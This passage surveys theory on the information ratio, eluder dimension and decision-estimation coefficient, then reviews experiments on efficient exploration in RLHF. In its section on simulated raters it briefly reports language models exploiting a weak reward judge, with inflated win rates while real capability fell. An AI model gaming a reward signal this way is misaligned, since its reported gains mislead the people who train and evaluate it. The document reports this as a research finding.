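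*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, which Lu, Van Roy and four co-authors posted in 2021, addresses this by letting the designer choose a learning target. The target might be a policy that is good enough, or the answer to a simpler question about the environment. The information ratio then counts only information about the target. Regret is the sum of the reward the agent loses while learning the target and the reward it loses because the target is imperfect. A more modest target reduces the first loss but increases the second. In the same year, Arumugam and Van Roy developed methods that let the agent calculate this trade-off itself.

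*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2022), by Dong, Van Roy and Zhengyuan Zhou, is about what an agent should remember. Their agent summarises its history as one of a limited number of states, such as its last few observations. Its learning time depends on the number of these states and on how long it takes to evaluate a good policy, but not on the complexity of the environment. However, the summary may leave out something important, which limits how well the agent can eventually do. Van Roy describes the algorithm, a form of Q-learning, as a proof of what is attainable, not a practical method.

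### How other researchers used the ratio

One of the most important uses of the information ratio outside the group was in Sébastien Bubeck and Ronen Eldan's 2016 proof about bandit convex optimization. In this problem, an agent repeatedly picks a point and incurs a loss, and an adversary may change the loss function each time, as long as it stays convex (bowl-shaped). By bounding the information ratio in a Bayesian version of the problem, Bubeck and Eldan proved that regret can grow only with the square root of T in any number of dimensions, which had been an open question for about a decade. The proof shows that a suitable algorithm exists but doesn't provide an efficient one.

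In *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (2018), Johannes Kirschner and Andreas Krause removed the need for a prior. Their version estimates regret and information from confidence bounds, and its guarantees hold for each environment separately instead of on average over a prior. They studied options with different amounts of noise. If one option's results vary ten times as widely as another's, the agent needs 100 times as many tries to estimate its average equally well. IDS accounts for this difference when choosing an option, but Thompson sampling and the usual optimistic methods don't. With Tor Lattimore, Kirschner and Krause later extended the method to problems in which the agent doesn't see its own rewards.

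Krause and Kirschner also worked with Nikolay Nikolov and Felix Berkenkamp on a version for neural networks, *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The method measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within a bootstrapped ensemble and estimates the noise in the rewards separately. It outperformed several other exploration methods on Atari games. But it scores each action by what the agent would learn about that action's own value, so it can miss what the action would reveal about other actions.

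More recent work suggests that the uncertainty estimates are a weak point. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), which Krause co-wrote, describes methods of this kind, including the 2019 one, as brittle. In a simple curve-fitting test, an ensemble of ten networks became too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding fixed random networks, as Osband had done in 2018, caused another problem in value learning, because their random outputs acted like noise in the rewards. Diaz-Bone and colleagues corrected for both problems, and their method explored more effectively, but it used optimism instead of IDS.

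An ensemble also limits how much information an agent can appear to gain. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, point out that if ten models stand in for the whole posterior, the most an agent can learn is which of the ten is right. This is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and a single observation may provide all of it. Their alternative avoids this ceiling by adding up the models' disagreement across all the features they predict, but it ignores some correlations between the features and is no longer a strict upper bound on the information. Their agents explore without rewards, so they don't use IDS, but IDS would have the same ceiling if an ensemble stood in for its posterior.

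### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension, another measure of how hard a problem is to learn, a year before the information ratio. It is roughly the number of times an agent can mispredict an action's result even when it uses all its earlier results.

An action depends on a list of earlier ones if any two possible reward functions that nearly agree on the whole list also nearly agree on that action. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list in which no action depends on those before it. It is K for K unrelated actions, but roughly d for a linear bandit with d features, however many actions the bandit has. Russo and Van Roy used it to bound the regret of optimistic agents and then of Thompson sampling.

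The eluder dimension is defined by the longest list, so it doesn't account for shortcuts. In the example with 100 actions, it is 99 with or without the revealing action. It has still become a standard tool, partly because it doesn't require a prior and applies to many kinds of reward function.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the eluder dimension in a theory of learning from several imperfect judges. The agent acts for N episodes and gets M judgements on each one. Each judge's choice probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all the episodes. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, regret grows like √(N/M) + ω, and no algorithm can do better in terms of these three quantities. A standard method that treats all the judgements as unbiased can have a regret of ω√N. With 10,000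 episodes, four judges and ω = 10, the standard method's rate is 1,000 and the paper's is 60. When the reward function isn't linear, the eluder dimension is part of the factor that multiplies these rates.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adapts the measure for agents that receive comments instead of rewards. Xu is the current student of Van Roy's mentioned earlier, although the work began during an internship at Microsoft Research. The paper's transfer eluder dimension measures how well feedback on earlier actions predicts the reward of a new one. Suppose a problem has five steps with ten possible answers for each. If the agent learns only whether the whole solution is right, the dimension is on the order of 100,000. It falls to about 50 if the feedback identifies the first mistake and to about 5 if it also corrects that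 mistake.

Xu and colleagues also built an agent in which a language model proposes several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it acts on the most optimistic hypothesis. The agent performed better than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper.

However, their measure, the transfer eluder dimension, can be misleading. If the feedback reveals the best action but nothing about the rewards, the problem is trivial, yet the dimension can be infinite. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for a measure based on the information that feedback provides about the best action, which is also the denominator of the information ratio.

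### The decision-estimation coefficient

Russo and Van Roy left open whether the information ratio was the right measure of a problem's difficulty. A low ratio proves that an agent can learn efficiently, but a high one doesn't prove that every agent will struggle. Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin proposed an alternative in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). Their decision-estimation coefficient starts from the agent's current estimate of the environment and considers every environment that might be the real one. For each, it takes

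expected regret − γ × (how different the outcomes would be from the estimate),

where γ sets the value of information. The agent chooses the mix of actions that makes the largest of these numbers as small as possible, and that number is the coefficient.

A low coefficient, like a low information ratio, means that the agent either loses little or learns a lot. If the information ratio is at most Γ, then regret minus γ times the information is at most Γ/(4γ), so a bound on the ratio also bounds a difference of the same form as the coefficient. But the coefficient is defined by the worst environment instead of an average over a prior, and it also gives lower bounds, which show that no algorithm can do well when the coefficient is large.

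The corresponding algorithm is also hard to compute, because it has to find the worst environment for each possible mix of actions. In 2022 Foster, Rakhlin, Ayush Sekhari and Karthik Sridharan studied problems in which an adversary can change the environment, and showed that the coefficient is closely related to a version of Russo and Van Roy's information ratio.

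## Learning from human feedback: the group's experiments and what others found

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. In the usual version, the model writes two responses to a prompt and a human rater picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt, to thousands of these choices. They then train the language model to write responses with high scores. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the first with probability

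e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater has a 73% chance of choosing a response whose reward is one point higher than the alternative's. Each choice a rater makes costs money and provides at most one bit of information, so it matters which pairs the raters see. Selecting those pairs is a bandit problem in which each action is a pair of responses and the agent never observes the reward.

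### Reward models that show how unsure they are

A conventional reward model can't separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness in people's choices. An epistemic neural network (ENN) can, because it has an extra random input called the epistemic index. If the output changes a lot as the index varies, epistemic uncertainty is high. The simplest ENN is an ensemble, in which the index selects which member's output to use. An epinet uses less computation than an ensemble. It is a small network attached to a larger one, and it uses the index and the larger network's internal features to compute a correction that is added to the larger network's output.

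In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an early language model, on the examples with the most epistemic uncertainty and matched ordinary training with half the labels. A year earlier, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had concluded that ensembles didn't give language models useful uncertainty estimates. Irving also co-wrote the 2023 paper, which reported that ensembles did help and that an epinet did as well with less computation.

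### The 2024 experiment

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, applied ENNs to RLHF. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the agent picked two of them for comparison. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro stood in for the human raters. The experiment compared four ways of picking the pair:

- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
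- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and makes no use of uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across an ensemble of ten reward models.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a reward model from the ensemble twice and takes the best response under each draw, redrawing if the two responses are the same.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many choices to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000 choices. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax gathers information whether or not it helps to find good responses. It may, for example, use choices to find out which of two poor responses is worse.

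The language model, Gemini Nano, stayed unchanged throughout this experiment. For each test prompt, it generated 100 responses, and the system returned the one with the highest predicted reward.

### The 2026 experiment

Asghari and colleagues trained the language model as well, starting from a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They used 200,000 prompts from an internal collection routinely used for this kind of training. The simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, made one choice per prompt. The win rate was the average probability, over 1,000 other prompts, that this rater would prefer the trained model's response to one from the original Gemma model.

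They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | When training happens | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The original model | Once, after all the choices | Two random responses |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest retrained model | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Two random responses |
| Online RLHF | The current model | After every 64 choices | Two at random from 16 |
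| Information-directed exploration | The current model | After every 64 choices | The most uncertain pair from 16 |

Information-directed exploration repeats the following steps:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the choice probability for every pair, and the algorithm selects the pair with the highest variance.
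3. The rater chooses, and the algorithm updates the main reward model and the ensemble.
4. The algorithm updates the language model, using the reward model's predictions for the selected pairs and for the responses with the highest and lowest scores. It then does the same for 64 more prompts without asking the rater anything.

The 100 reward models share one large network and differ only in small additions, some of which have fixed random weights, as in Osband's 2018 method. Together, the additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

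For one prompt, the language model had to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the reward model would learn something from a choice between them.

With earlier online methods, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an "affirmative nudge". If the reward model predicts that a response will win with probability p, the basic update changes the response's probability in proportion to p − 1/2. For a pair with p = 0.6, the better response gets a signal of +0.1 and the worse one −0.1. The nudge adds a small positive number to both, so adding 0.01 would make the signals +0.11 and −0.09. Reducing the learning rate or going back to a version of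 the model from before the collapse gave a lower win rate than the nudge did. The nudge may work because making a response less likely can shift probability toward even worse text, which the nudge counteracts by slightly favouring whatever the model has written.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. This measured gain of more than tenfold comes from online updating, the nudge and exploration together. All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF over the full run, and information-directed exploration did particularly well. Asghari and colleagues credit both online updating and exploration with enormous gains but don't quantify either. The fairest test of exploration is the comparison with online RLHF, because the two algorithms differ mainly in how they pick the pair.

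The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, in which a million choices with information-directed exploration would match a billion under offline RLHF. This figure comes from extrapolating the curve for information-directed exploration to five times the amount of data collected, and the curve for offline RLHF to 5,000 times that amount. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, it would have to more than double each time the number of choices doubles.

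The projection also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%. In the 2024 experiment, every curve seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. The gain would be smaller than projected if information-directed exploration levelled off, but if offline RLHF levelled off first, it might never catch up, however much data it used. Outside researchers can't easily check the result because Asghari and colleagues chose not to publish enough detail to reproduce it.

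### The return of infomax

Information-directed exploration, the 2026 algorithm's method, maximises the variance of the choice probability, whereas Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling weighs information against expected regret. The 2026 rule is infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. None of the four algorithms in the 2026 comparison used double Thompson sampling, so the experiment doesn't show which rule is better in the new setting.

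Infomax may work better when the language model is also learning. In 2024 a fixed model wrote 100 candidates per prompt, so infomax always had poor responses to compare. In 2026 a model that kept improving wrote only 16. The larger ensemble may also have made the variance a more reliable guide. This is conjecture, but an experiment by another group gives it some support.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, also trained the language model while collecting choices. Double Thompson sampling produced the best responses during training, which matters if the raters are customers using a product. But when only the trained model's performance counted, a rule much like infomax learned faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling tends to compare two similarly good responses, which gives the language model little to learn from. The best rule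 for training combined the two approaches, using Thompson sampling to pick one response and then pairing it with the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give another reason not to rely on uncertainty alone. Suppose half of an ensemble predicts that response A will beat response B by one point, and the other half predicts five points. The predicted probabilities of A being chosen are 73% and 99%, so both halves favor A. For another pair, the predicted leads are +0.5 and −0.5, with probabilities of 62% and 38%, so the halves disagree about which response is better. Infomax would ask about the first pair because its probabilities are slightly further apart, while Zhao and Jun would ask about the second. But their goal is to predict the winner of every pair, and the size of a lead can still matter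 for training a language model.

### Methods from other groups

Liu and colleagues' method, SEA, is one of the closest descendants of the 2024 experiment. It uses an ensemble of reward models to pick pairs of responses, but it trains the language model with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar method, which learns from choices without a reward model. The ensemble also labels some pairs itself, which gives the language model extra training data without more human choices.

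Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summarising online posts, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model as the rater. SEA needed between a half and a fifth as many choices as online DPO with random pairs. They also tested the 2024 approach of training only the reward model. That approach stopped improving once its reward model had converged, because the language model's responses weren't getting any better.

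Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, asked which prompts need a rater at all. For each prompt, every reward model in the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest out of 20. If the votes are widely split, the rater makes a choice; otherwise, the ensemble supplies the label. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a separate language model judges the responses, with a correction for length. The number of rater choices is in brackets.

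| Starting model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30–40% fewer choices than SEA, but its score was clearly higher only for the Qwen model. The result for the largest model comes from a single run. When Singhal and colleagues sent the rater the same share of prompts but picked them at random, performance fell, so the saving depends partly on which prompts are sent. Their simulated rater always prefers the response with the higher score, which makes its choices more consistent than those of real people. In the 2024 DeepMind experiment, by contrast, the simulated rater gave the same answer twice only about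 62% of the time.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, kept the trade-off that infomax leaves out. Their agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

expected reward + (λ/2) × information about the environment,

where λ sets how much the information is worth. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, they proved that Bayesian regret grows roughly like H²√(SAT). This improves by a factor of √(SA) on an earlier bound for a similar method that observes rewards directly. With ten states and five actions, the factor is about seven.

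The theorem applies only after a sufficiently large number of episodes, and it assumes that people's choices eventually make the posterior converge to the true environment. The information term also includes what the agent would learn from seeing the rewards, although in RLHF the agent sees only the choices.

Other researchers cite the 2024 experiment as evidence that exploration helps, but use optimism instead of posterior sampling. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to direct preference optimization (DPO) for responses unlike those in earlier comparisons. They report that their method outperforms several other exploration methods. Their regret bound assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

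### Evidence that choosing pairs may not help

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that actively choosing which pairs of responses to compare didn't reliably increase the win rate over choosing them at random. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be more helpful, less harmful or better at following instructions. With active selection, each cycle of asking for feedback and updating took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already write such varied and informative responses that choosing among them adds little.

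However, they tested only one selection rule, and it doesn't use an ENN. The rule picks prompts for which the language model's output has high entropy, then pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in reward. High entropy can mean that a prompt has many good answers, as a request for a poem does. A large predicted difference is almost the opposite of what infomax selects for, since there is little to learn from a comparison with a clear winner. Liu and colleagues had tested a similar rule, and its advantage over random selection had almost disappeared at 6.9 billion parameters, while SEA still had an advantage.

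The broader argument about modern models is harder to dismiss, because Liu and colleagues used an older family of models. SEA and AERO did beat online DPO on newer models in the AERO experiments, but both also train on labels from their own ensembles, so better pairs may not fully explain their advantage.

Active selection did have one benefit in Oh and colleagues' experiments. When they trained a small Gemma model to be less harmful, random selection sometimes badly damaged the model's general abilities. With one of the judges, average accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 percentage points under random selection but did not fall under active selection.

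Ensembles may also become less informative as models grow. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that epistemic uncertainty can collapse in larger networks. He suggests that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than their parts, so several large networks may agree even where they have little data. Kirsch showed this collapse in simple networks and image models, not in reward models for language. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) cite his later work among their reasons for not trying to make language models Bayesian. They would instead apply Bayesian methods to the system that decides when to use each model or tool.

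The 2026 DeepMind design may avoid part of this problem, because its ensemble members are small and the fixed random networks help keep them different. But the members all share one large network, so the ensemble can't represent uncertainty about the features that network has learned. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work.

### What simulated raters leave out

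Both DeepMind experiments used simulated raters, and the same simulator supplied the training choices and judged the results, so a model can improve its win rate by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Oh and colleagues saw an extreme case with a weak judge, where win rates often exceeded 90% while accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten percentage points. The DeepMind simulators were much stronger, but a win rate alone can't rule out a milder form of this problem.

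The simulators also choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which Xu, Dong, Lu and their co-authors criticised in *RLHF and IIA* (2023). The model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that a new option doesn't change the relative odds of the existing ones. Suppose people are equally likely to choose the answers "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline", which means nearly the same as "cat", shouldn't make them less likely to choose "dog", but under IIA the probability of "dog" falls from a half to a third if all three have the same score. The paper shows that reward models based on this assumption can give a language model an incentive to write undesirable responses. Because the simulated raters satisfy the assumption by design, the DeepMind experiments can't show how much the assumption matters with real people.

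The evidence that the work has reached users is still Van Roy's own statement about Google products, in Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy*. He doesn't say which of the algorithms the products use or how much human feedback this has saved.
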